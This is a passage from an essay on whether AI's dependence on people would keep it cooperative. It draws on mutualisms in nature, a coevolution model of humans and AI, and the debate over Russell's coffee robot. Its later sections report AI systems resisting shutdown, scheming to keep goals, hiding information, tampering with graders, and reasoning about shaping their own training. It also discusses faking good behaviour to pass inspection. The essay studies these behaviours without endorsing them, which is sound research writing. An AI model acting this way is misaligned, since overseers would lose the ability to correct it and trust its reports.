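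An organism doesn't need a brain to penalize a partner that stops cooperating. Soybeans house bacteria in lumps on their roots and feed them in return for nitrogen. Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) surrounded some of these lumps with a gas containing almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria inside could supply almost none. The plants let less oxygen through to those lumps, and the bacteria there multiplied less.

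None of this protects a partner that is no longer needed. Soybeans in heavily fertilised soil get nitrogen without the bacteria and grow fewer root nodules to house them.

### Honeyguides

Humans have formed a few mutualisms with much less intelligent wild animals. Greater honeyguides are African birds that eat beeswax but can rarely get at it by themselves. People can open a bees' nest with fire and tools but may search for hours without finding one. The bird leads honey-hunters to a nest with a chattering call, and they subdue the bees, take the honey and leave wax behind. Van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022), in *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, suggest that the partnership may be hundreds of thousands of years old.

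Honey-hunters in northern Mozambique summon honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg compared this call with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness. With the call, the chance that a honeyguide would guide them rose from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the overall chance of finding a bees' nest this way rose from 17 to 54 per cent.

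The partnership is easy to sustain because the hunters mainly want the honey and the bird wants the wax, but both sides can cheat. Honeyguides can eat wax at nests that other birds found, which Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023) examine in *Guides and cheats*. Hadza hunters in Tanzania often burn or hide the wax, which keeps the bird hungry and willing to guide again. According to a widespread belief, a cheated honeyguide takes revenge by leading people to a dangerous animal. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) describes four occasions on which birds did lead people to animals other than bees, including snakes, but concludes that punishment is an unlikely explanation, so the bird seems to have no effective way to penalize people who keep everything.

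The honeyguide also cannot make people need honey. Van der Wal and her colleagues report that the cooperation has disappeared from many places in recent generations. People who can buy sugar or keep bees in hives have little reason to follow a bird. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025) documents some who continue because they enjoy it. Of 77 hunters in Eswatini who used honeyguides, 74 made sounds to hold the bird's attention on the way, and some promised it a share. Where people have stopped, the honeyguide loses an important source of wax but can live on insects.

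### Fishing with dolphins at Laguna

At Laguna in southern Brazil, fishers and wild bottlenose dolphins have caught migrating mullet together for more than a century. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the fish. The dolphins herd a school towards the bank and then give a cue, usually a sudden deep dive, and the fishers throw their nets. Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge recorded both the fishers and the dolphins with drones, sonar and underwater microphones for *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism* (2023).

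When dolphins were present, fishers were about 17 times more likely to catch any mullet, and they caught nearly four times as many. The estimate of 17 is imprecise (its confidence interval runs from under 4 to about 300), but even the lower end is a large gain. Timing also mattered. Fishers responded correctly to a dolphin's cue in 46 per cent of interactions, and those responses produced 86 per cent of the catch.

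*Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* (Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dolphins and fishers simply both turn up when fish are plentiful, using counts of mullet on sonar images over 14 days. Catches were larger when there were more fish, but coordination between dolphins and fishers mattered more.

The dolphins take some fish straight from the nets, and they probably find it easier to catch others once a net has broken up the school. Over 12 years, dolphins that fished with people had a survival rate about 13 per cent higher than those that did not. Cantor and colleagues attribute much of this difference to location, because cooperative dolphins stay near the fishing beach, away from illegal nets elsewhere in the lagoon. The other dolphins were 3.3 times more likely to die in such nets. On this account, much of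 the survival benefit comes from avoiding a danger that people create. Some of the difference could also reflect differences between the animals, since each dolphin has its own habits.

The partnership is declining as mullet become scarcer and the participating fishers less experienced. In a simulation by Cantor and colleagues, a collapse of the mullet stock ended the practice within 40 to 60 years. It survived the collapse only when people both encouraged the fishers to continue and removed the illegal nets. Without such measures, former partners may compete for the remaining fish. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* (2025) warns that when prey is scarce, the relationship can shift so that only one side benefits or one steals the other's food.

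Other partnerships have already ended. Whalers and orcas hunted together in Australia for nearly a century, until European settlers forced the Indigenous people involved to leave the area. Indigenous accounts from North America describe people and wolves hunting bison together, but settlers without that tradition later exterminated wolves across most of the United States. The honeyguide fared better, because the people who stopped needing it had no reason to harm it and left it enough to live on. The weaker partner can survive the end of a mutualism, but the stronger partner then has one less reason to spare it.

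### The claim that machines will need people

The English writer Samuel Butler applied this reasoning to machines four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, he predicted that machines would eventually rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

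The letter is partly satire, and it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. But Butler saw the main weakness of his own argument, which is that machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and people would want to build machines that could. His comparison with farm animals is also less comforting than he made it sound, because farmers depend on sheep and keep more than a billion of them, but still decide how each one lives and when it dies.

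Richards and colleagues made a similar argument 160 years later, comparing AI's need for people to people's need for oxygen-producing plants. But people have cleared a large share of the world's forests, and Aelys Humphreys and colleagues (2019) counted 571 plant species that have disappeared since the mid-eighteenth century. Needing plants gives people a reason to keep only as many as they need. Similarly, if an AI needed ten million engineers and technicians, that dependence would give it no reason to look after the other eight billion people.

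The argument also assumes that the AI acts to secure its own future, since otherwise needing people would not matter to it. Russell starts from the same assumption, a case of instrumental convergence, but draws the opposite conclusion. An AI that wants to keep running has a reason to protect the people it relies on today, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it also has a reason to stop relying on them.

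### When a stronger party gains from trade

People who expect AI to trade with humans often hear the reply that humans do not trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that this reply wrongly assumes ants have nothing people want, or only things people could simply take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks inside walls or chase pests off crops, and people could not get this work done by killing them.

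Ants would also be cheap to hire. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar. Grace guesses that $5 a day would be attractive pay, and that for this a colony could keep a small cafeteria's floor free of crumbs. Both sides would benefit even if the ants only promised to leave a house in exchange for a plate of honey. People do not make such deals because they cannot tell the ants what they want or what they would pay, and an ant may not be able to remember and keep an agreement.

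AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. Grace concludes that people may not become useless to AI as easily as the comparison suggests, but she accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do.

Trade can still benefit both sides at that point, as economists have argued since David Ricardo. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 100 units of research or 50 repairs, while a person can do either one unit of research or one repair. The AI gives up two units of research for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person one and a half units of research for each repair, both gain, even though the AI is far better at both jobs.

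The example shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that the stronger party gains more from trade than from theft, or that the person can earn enough to live on. A person needs land and energy, and if machines could produce more with these than the person does, a stronger party would gain most by taking them. Trade protects the weaker side only if something also protects its property, or if what it offers is worth more than everything it uses up.

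### Lo and Zhao's model

Butler's conjecture can also take an evolutionary form that doesn't require machines to think about their future. If AI systems that help people end up with more copies than others, helpful behaviour will spread. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Chaoyi Zhao test this idea mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They find that dependence on people can favour helpful behaviour, but only under narrow conditions.

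#### How it works

An individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that share inherited behaviour, such as members of one AI model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

In each generation, an instance can either use everything it earns to make more copies, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or spend part of its earnings on a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour. "Aligned" here describes only what an instance does, not its goals, and an aligned lineage is one whose instances often help people.

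Helping slows a lineage's growth, so it can spread only if it brings some compensating advantage. In the model that advantage is repair. Now and then a shock, such as a power failure or a fault in shared software, hits every instance in a lineage at once, and the instances need repair to continue. People do some of the repairs and try to give them to instances that helped. The model uses these quantities:

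- p is the probability of a shock in any generation.
- c is the cost of alignment, the share of its earnings that an aligned instance gives up.
- s is targeting accuracy, the probability that people repair an aligned instance after a shock. They repair a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they never make a mistake, and at s = 0.5 they repair instances regardless of behaviour.
- h<sub>H</sub> is human repair capacity and h<sub>A</sub> is the lineage's capacity to repair itself, both measured in the number of instances carried into the next generation.

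In a normal generation, a lineage in which a share f of the instances are aligned grows in proportion to 1 − fc. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If people repair only aligned instances and the lineage cannot repair itself, the number that survive a shock is proportional to f. The lineage then does best with the share that maximises

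p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − fc),

which is f = p/c. Imperfect targeting and self-repair both reduce this share. If people offer repair but no rewards in normal times, the general formula is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>)/(2s − 1),

with f* set to zero if the result is negative and to one if it exceeds one. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. From this the formula subtracts the repairs that self-directed instances get by mistake, and then the repairs that the lineage can do without people.

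#### A worked example

Suppose a shock comes in 2 per cent of generations (p = 0.02) and helping people reduces an instance's earnings by a fifth (c = 0.2). A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times, but if it can't repair itself and people target perfectly, the first shock wipes it out. A lineage that always helps gets through shocks well but gives up a fifth of its growth in every normal generation. A lineage in which a tenth of the instances help eventually outgrows both.

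| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair as a share of human repair capacity | Favoured share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | about 5% |
| 1 | above about 10% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | about 5% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0 |
| below about 0.915 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a lineage stops gaining from helpfulness once it can do a tenth of the repairs that people can. Targeting accuracy of 0.95 or self-repair of 5 per cent alone halves the favoured share, and the two together reduce it to zero.

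If people repair every lineage equally (s = 0.5), the favoured share is zero however much AI depends on them. A lineage that makes people healthier or richer also helps its competitors, because people can then do more repairs for every lineage. This counts against the simple form of Butler's conjecture. Dependence favours helpful behaviour only if people can recognise and reward that behaviour, much as a fish can leave a cleaner that bites.

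Rewards in normal times are more powerful than repairs. If people give the instances they favour extra resources worth a share B of normal earnings, selection favours complete alignment once

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c,

a condition with the same form as Hamilton's rule about helping relatives. In the example, this takes a reward of 20 per cent with perfect targeting, or 25 per cent if targeting accuracy is 0.9.

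#### How the protection can wear away

Lo and Zhao show several ways these conditions can fail. A lineage can spend its resources on its own repair capacity rather than on helping people. Once this yields more repair per unit of resources than helping does, the favoured share of resources for helping drops abruptly to zero. Growth in the number of instances can alone have a similar effect. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each instance gets less of it as the number grows, while its capacity for self-repair stays the same.

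People may also stop rewarding good behaviour, because checking what AI systems do takes effort and benefits everyone, including those who don't check. If the benefits are completely shared, people who check do worse than those who don't, and checking dies out. Checking can survive if those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only when enough people already check.

Restricting the copying of badly behaved systems controls them only within limits. In Lo and Zhao's example, the penalty is a cut in the number of copies, and inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. Real compliance is the most successful strategy if the cut is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A smaller cut leaves self-directed behaviour advantageous. A larger one makes it worthwhile to fake good behaviour, because inspectors still penalise some honest instances by mistake. Lo and Zhao point to an OpenAI evaluation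 in 2026 in which many of some 1,200 AI agents spent their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

#### When both populations survive

A little helpful behaviour may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao model the growth rate of the human population as

γ + Λ × (f × β<sub>+</sub> − (1 − f) × β<sub>−</sub>).

Here γ is the rate at which people would multiply without AI, β<sub>+</sub> is the good that aligned activity does them, β<sub>−</sub> is the harm that self-directed activity does, and Λ measures AI's influence, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that influence can grow without limit, human survival requires an aligned share above

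β<sub>−</sub> ÷ (β<sub>+</sub> + β<sub>−</sub>).

If a unit of aligned activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, the required share is one half. The 10 per cent in the worked example would be enough only if the good per unit were more than nine times the harm per unit.

Below the required share, the outcome depends on how much AI relies on human repairs. If AI can outgrow people without any, its numbers keep rising and the human population falls towards zero. If AI cannot repair itself at all, and human repair capacity shrinks with the human population, AI cannot drive people to extinction. As people become fewer, each shock destroys more of the AI population, so its harmful influence fades and the human population recovers. Complete dependence therefore prevents human extinction even when it does not make AI helpful, but the human population still declines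 before it recovers.

Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on chance. A larger human population can do more repairs, which makes helping people more worthwhile and so lets them multiply further. This feedback can also work in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of them, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations. In one run with five shocks in the first human generation, people flourished. In another with only one early shock, AI multiplied too quickly and the human population collapsed. Frequent early shocks can help people in this model because they slow AI's growth.

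#### Limitations

No one has measured the model's main quantities, so Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They drew 400,000 random combinations of plausible-looking values. With no self-repair and no rewards, the aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. A reward worth 20 per cent of earnings raised this to 36.4 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and are not probabilities of human survival.

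The model mostly assumes that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to what selection favours. In simulations without that assumption, the adjustment typically took 12 to 45 human generations, which is at least several centuries. Engineers would redesign the systems many times in that period. The model also assumes that instances in a lineage act independently. If they all act together, a lineage cannot reduce its risk by mixing the two kinds of behaviour, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. The model also leaves out AI systems that plan, form strategies or influence the institutions that judge them.

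Another weakness is that Lo and Zhao assume self-directed activity harms people instead of deriving the harm from an economic model. The human decline follows partly from that assumption. Companies today run more copies of systems that customers pay for, which is closer to the model's case with rewards than to its case with repairs alone. The repairs-only case is therefore a pessimistic description of the present, although customer demand doesn't guarantee alignment, because customers can pay for things that are bad for them.

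Another formal model, in Chakraborty's (2026) *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, produces a more hopeful result by adding governance. In this model, humans and AI supply each other's needs under rules that limit conflict. Moderately strong governance leads to stable coexistence with little domination in the simulations, while too little can lead to domination and too much can hold back development. But the equations include governance as a stabilising force, so they cannot show that real governments would have this effect.

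### Merging into one individual

A mutualism is most secure when neither partner can reproduce without the other. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from free-living bacteria that entered another cell more than a billion years ago. They now have only 37 genes of their own and pass from parent to child with the rest of the cell. Biologists call such a merger an evolutionary transition in individuality, because natural selection begins to act on the combined unit.

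The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks humans and AI could go through a transition of this kind. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that outside conditions can start the process before the partners have evolved any way to reproduce together. He illustrates this with an experiment that began with a community of red and green bacteria in each of 60 small wells. Every two days, researchers discarded the half of the communities furthest from an equal mix and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, both colours were still present. When the researchers instead chose communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over completely.

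Rainey thinks society could do the same for people and AI. If everyone had to carry an AI device, and each child's device received a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices, some combinations of person and AI would leave more descendants than others, and their children would inherit both parts. Selection would favour AI that helped its family to reproduce, and people and AI would come to depend more on each other. In 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the proposal further, asking whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual.

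Such a merger would tie AI's success to that of its human partners more closely than trade or repairs could. But people today use a small number of models that companies replace every few months, and children do not inherit their parents' versions. Families therefore differ little in their AI, and the differences do not last, so selection can have almost no effect. Selection would also take many human generations, while AI changes within months. A government could impose the necessary rules, and Rainey himself worries about malicious uses. Even if the process worked, the result might not be attractive, since selection would favor larger families rather than happier or freer people.

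### AI's reliance on human labour in 2026

AI relies on people for much less mental work than it did when Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023. Lo and Zhao had AI systems derive several of their mathematical results and check one another's work. They report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Physical work has changed less. An AI could do without people only if machines ran the whole chain of production that Richards and colleagues described, from mines to data centres. Driverless trucks already carry iron ore in Australia, and robots move silicon wafers around chip factories. But people still build and repair these machines, and no one has automated the whole chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. It relies on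 printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, which employed over 40,000 people. Each of the most advanced of its machines contains around 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries.

If all this work stopped, existing AI systems would not last long. Most power grids would fail within days or weeks without operators and fuel deliveries. Even with a secure power supply, chips and cooling equipment wear out within years. An AI agent can restart a crashed program or restore a copy from a backup, but it needs people to build and install a replacement for a burnt-out transformer. In Lo and Zhao's terms, AI has some capacity to repair its software but very little to repair its hardware.

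AI's reliance on human labour gives people power over it only if they can withhold that labour. Most workers never decide which AI system their work supports. A technician at a power station keeps the grid running for every customer, and a chip factory sells to whoever its managers and government allow. If one company or country refused to support a dangerous system, another might support it for profit or military advantage. People could also lose this power well before machines replace every human worker. In the worked example, where an AI instance gives up a fifth of its earnings by helping, helping stops being worthwhile once AI can do about a tenth as much repair work as people can.

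## Where the drive to dominate comes from

Even an AI that did not depend on people would need a reason to act against them, and many sceptics doubt that it would have one. They think humans and chimpanzees struggle for power because evolution gave them a desire for it, and that a machine that did not evolve would lack that desire, however intelligent it was.

### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and point out that this ability does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals both intelligence and goals. People tend to confuse the two because intelligence helped their primate ancestors gain rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun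 expect them to serve whatever goals people set.

Pinker had made the point more sharply a few years earlier, in a passage that *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes. He complains that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and says that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

In a 2023 social media post, LeCun added two comparisons. Orangutans are clever, he wrote, but have no drive to dominate because they are not a social species, whereas chimpanzees, baboons and wolves do have that drive. He also pointed to people who work for politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly do not want the boss's job. LeCun expects engineers to design AI to be like these staff, so that humans remain the "apex species", by which he means the species that sets the agenda.

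LeCun still holds this view. In a February talk reported in ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired that wish into them, and that people would not do so. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told Fortune in October that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, but think that the kind of selection acting on AI could still produce one.

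Field studies can test the argument's claim about animals, but not its claim that machines without the drive to dominate would be safe.

### Rank among animals

To measure dominance within a group, biologists record which of two animals gives way when they meet over food, a mate or a place to rest. They then look for a ranking in which each animal yields to those above it. If few encounters contradict the ranking, the group has a clear hierarchy. The hierarchy is based only on the outcomes of these encounters, so it does not by itself show that any animal is striving for a higher rank.

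Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe first described a dominance hierarchy in animals, the pecking order of hens, in the early 1920s. Biologists have since found hierarchies in fish, crayfish and paper wasps. An animal therefore does not need much intelligence to compete for rank, which supports Zador and LeCun's main point. Their examples from more intelligent animals are less well supported.

#### Orangutans

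Orangutans are a poor example of an intelligent animal with no interest in dominance. Females mostly forage alone and avoid one another, but fully grown males can injure each other badly when they meet near a fertile female. These males have large cheek pads, weigh about twice as much as females, and advertise themselves with calls that carry through the forest. In Sumatra, some males stay small and without pads for many years, probably in part because a dominant male lives nearby. Zador and LeCun mention that males occasionally fight over females, but LeCun's later post leaves this out.

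Even female orangutans can be violent. Marzec and colleagues (2016) described an attack in Borneo in which a young female, with a male's help, fatally injured an older female.

#### Elephants

Zador and LeCun say that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or leadership by a matriarch. The evidence on this species broadly supports them. De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2017) watched female Asian elephants in Sri Lanka and could not rank them in a clear hierarchy.

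Archie and colleagues (2006) found that female African savannah elephants at Amboseli, in Kenya, had consistent hierarchies within families, in which older and larger females dominated younger and smaller ones. The oldest female also seems to matter as a leader. When Karen McComb and colleagues played recordings of lions to elephant families, those with older matriarchs were better at recognising male lions, which are more dangerous than females.

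De Silva and her colleagues point to habitat to explain the difference. The Sri Lankan elephants had richer and steadier food than their African relatives, so they had less to gain from fighting over it. Nothing suggests that African elephants are more intelligent than Asian ones.

#### Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves

Male chimpanzees fit LeCun's account well. They form alliances, challenge rivals and tend to father more young when they rank high. Females at Gombe, in Tanzania, also have ranks, but Foerster and colleagues (2016) found that they moved up as older females died and hardly ever by challenging another female. Males therefore compete for rank much more than females do, although both belong to the same intelligent social species.

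In the savannah baboons of East Africa, a daughter usually takes a rank close to her mother's and may keep it for life, while a male wins his rank by fighting and loses it as he ages. Guinea baboons, close relatives in West Africa, also live in large groups, but their males are so tolerant of one another that researchers have struggled to rank them. As with the elephants, the two kinds of baboon behave very differently but have no known difference in intelligence. The comparison also shows that living in a group is not enough to make males compete openly for rank.

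David Mech (1999), who spent 13 summers with wild wolves on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, found that a typical pack is a family in which the parents lead their offspring. Contests for the top position were rare, although packs with several breeding adults can have fiercer rivalries. Young wolves usually become leaders by leaving home and starting their own families. The popular image of wolves fighting to become the alpha comes largely from captive packs of unrelated animals.

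#### What rank-seeking depends on

In these species, animals compete for rank where it brings something they can't easily get otherwise, such as scarce food or access to mates. Group living creates many of the opportunities to compete, but male orangutans compete without living in groups. Intelligence changes how an animal competes. At Gombe in 1964, a low-ranking chimpanzee called Mike rose to the top rank after he learned to bang empty kerosene cans together as he charged, which frightened larger males. Intelligence can also help low-ranking animals succeed despite their rank. Pawlowski, Lowen and Dunbar (1998) compared primate species and found that high-ranking males had a smaller mating advantage in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. They suggest that low-ranking males in those species use social skills to gain access to females.

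High-ranking male baboons tend to have more testosterone, but in many species the hormone rises when a male faces a challenge, so a high level can be a result of competing as well as a cause. In spotted hyenas, females usually dominate the males that join their clan, even though those males have more testosterone. Vullioud and colleagues (2019) found that the hyena that could count on more support from others generally won an encounter, and females born in the clan have more relatives to call on.

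Zador and LeCun also say that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This is true if it means the very smartest, but leaders are well above average in intelligence. Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) found that elected Swedish politicians had scored higher on military entrance tests than the population they represented. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) found in the same kind of data that the median chief executive of a large firm was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. These studies suggest that intelligence helps people who want power to get it, though they do not show that it makes people want power. This is a reason to worry about any intelligent system that acquires a desire for power from another source.

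### Displacement without rank

Zador and LeCun are therefore right that intelligence and the drive for rank are separate, even though several of their examples are wrong. But rank is a relation between members of one species, and the second species argument concerns what one species does to another. People hunted the moa to extinction for meat rather than to dominate it, and Pinker's own account of human hunting explains their success without referring to alpha males. A machine could likewise harm people while pursuing a goal other than dominance.

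### The coffee robot

Russell gave this reply to LeCun and Zador soon after their essay appeared, in a public Facebook exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A nearby human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell said that as long as there is any chance of being switched off, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

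Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and p is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

Zador and LeCun objected to what the example leaves out, and their objections fit into the same calculation. Let q be the chance that other people retaliate and stop the robot, and let d be a penalty that designers attach to harming anyone. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − q − d, so the robot does it only if

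p > q + d.

Zador argued that attacking people would be very risky for any robot that is not all-powerful, partly because people could build other robots to protect them. LeCun argued that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes.

Russell answered that he had not claimed every robot would behave like this, only that the danger does not depend on built-in emotions. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many exceptions to add each one to a machine's objective by hand. Zador unintentionally supplied an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming people would not prevent that, and Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he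 wants to avoid. Relying on retaliation also has the weakness that q falls as the machine becomes more capable.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks once the side effects became clear. Russell took this as proof that a large company could give a powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun saw an ordinary mistake that people had noticed and corrected. Facebook's engineers could correct it because the software did nothing to stop them, but Russell worries about systems that would resist correction.

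LeCun also cited orangutans as evidence that instrumental goals are weak. He argued that if animals sought power merely because it is useful, orangutans would seek it too. But a female orangutan eating scattered fruit would gain little by controlling her neighbours, so she has no instrumental reason to try. Money is a better test of how strong instrumental goals can be. Natural selection cannot have given people a specific drive for coins or bank balances. Most people pursue money mainly because it helps with nearly everything else they want, and some work for it all their lives.

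Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the two sides mainly disagreed about whether people can reliably give machines the right values. He suspected that a 99.9 per cent chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. LeCun also said in 2019 that the debate was premature because essentially no AI system was autonomous. That objection is much weaker now, since Lo and Zhao describe thousands of AI agents working together on a mathematical problem.

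### Goals that end and machines that defer

Designers have several ways to weaken the coffee robot's incentive to protect itself. LeCun first suggested in the exchange that this incentive disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. A machine given only short tasks would never have a reason to secure its long-term future. But people also want machines for work that does not end, such as running a power grid or a company. And a machine whose goal is to finish a short task still has a reason to resist interruption until it has finished.

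Bengio would go further and remove the goals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) discusses how he proposed at a summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without pursuing any goal, because goals could give it drives and desires. LeCun replied that AI should have goals, but that engineers should build it so that it can only fulfil them within guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes LeCun's view that such systems would be safe by construction, much as careful engineering and regulation make airliners safe. His company is still developing the technology, so nobody can yet check whether the guardrails work in a very capable machine. The difficulty with Bengio's proposal is that a system that only predicts can still tell someone which actions would achieve a goal, and carrying out those actions takes little extra software.

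Russell's own solution is to make the machine unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2017) analyses this approach. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it explains the plan and the owner always decides correctly, the owner blocks the action when it would be harmful, and the expected value is 6. The robot therefore does better by letting the owner control the off switch.

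The robot has less incentive to defer if its owner makes mistakes. If the owner misjudges the action with probability e, the value of deferring falls to 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to act on its own once e exceeds 0.4. The incentive also disappears if the robot becomes certain, rightly or wrongly, of what the owner wants. Deference is therefore harder to sustain in a machine much more intelligent than its owner, because the machine would have good reason to think its own judgement was better.

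Engineers can also train a system to behave well without changing its incentives in principle. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers taught two models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. Some serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

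### Clever staff and less clever leaders

LeCun now usually compares future AI to staff. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI will work like diligent research assistants who may be better at research than the scientists directing them, and that humans will still be in charge.

Clever people often work for less clever ones, but much of what restrains them would not restrain a machine. A minister's adviser needs a salary, can lose the job, would go to prison for a coup and could not run the country alone. The adviser is also only somewhat more intelligent than the minister. LeCun said in 2019 that law, punishment and the wish for social acceptance restrain people, and that machines will be easier to control because engineers can edit their objectives directly. He may be right, but a machine would then remain subordinate for a different reason from a human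 assistant, so the good record of human assistants is no evidence that it will.

That record is also mixed. The Ayyubid sultans of Egypt bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, as boys and had them trained for loyalty. In 1250 the Mamluks overthrew the dynasty and took the throne. They were able to do this because by then they controlled most of the sultans' military power.

LeCun says that most staff members do not want to replace their leader. Those who do are usually not a danger, because each would need help from colleagues who do not share the ambition. Copies of one AI model would not check each other in this way, because they would all have the same flaws. Hinton doubts that people could keep AI assistants submissive once the assistants were much more intelligent than people.

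A leader can also lose control while everyone remains obedient. A minister who cannot follow the arguments has to choose among the options the staff present, and can end up approving whatever they recommend. By LeCun's own definition, the minister would no longer be setting the agenda. This is close to the gradual loss of control that Russell fears, and nobody needs a drive to dominate for it to happen.

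### Whether current models try to preserve themselves

If instrumental convergence is right, we should expect capable AI systems to sometimes protect themselves or their goals without being told to. Researchers have looked for this in language models, and the results are suggestive but hard to interpret.

Several teams have given models a task and warned them that a shutdown would interrupt it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in one such experiment Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown about 90 per cent of the time, even under a strong version of the instructions, while OpenAI's models resisted to some degree. In an earlier experiment, researchers strongly instructed OpenAI's o1 to pursue a goal and then let it find out that it might be replaced. o1 sometimes schemed to protect the goal, and still did so, though much less often, without the strong instructions.

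A model that blocks a shutdown may simply be treating its task as the more important instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that models in a similar test stopped interfering once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. This explanation is consistent with Russell's argument, since his coffee robot also resists only for the sake of its task, but it suggests that clearer instructions can solve part of the problem.

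The most recent finding comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasoned that its actions might become training data and so shape how future versions behaved. It did so on routine tests that did not mention training and involved no such conflict of instructions. In some cases it avoided misbehaving because training might reinforce the misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Misaligned!*, quotes Apollo's estimate that this happened in about one or two of every thousand runs.

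The goals that GLM-5.3 protected appeared to the model to be the ones its developers intended, so some commentators thought it unfair to treat the behaviour as a warning sign. Højmark and Newman worry because the same reasoning would let a model with bad goals behave well during training and keep those goals. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, since a model's preferences are imperfect early in training and developers need to be able to correct them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit of protecting goals grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may start to reason about how its trainers will score it. If so, the habit developed during training and nobody hardwired it.

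#### Imitation of human text

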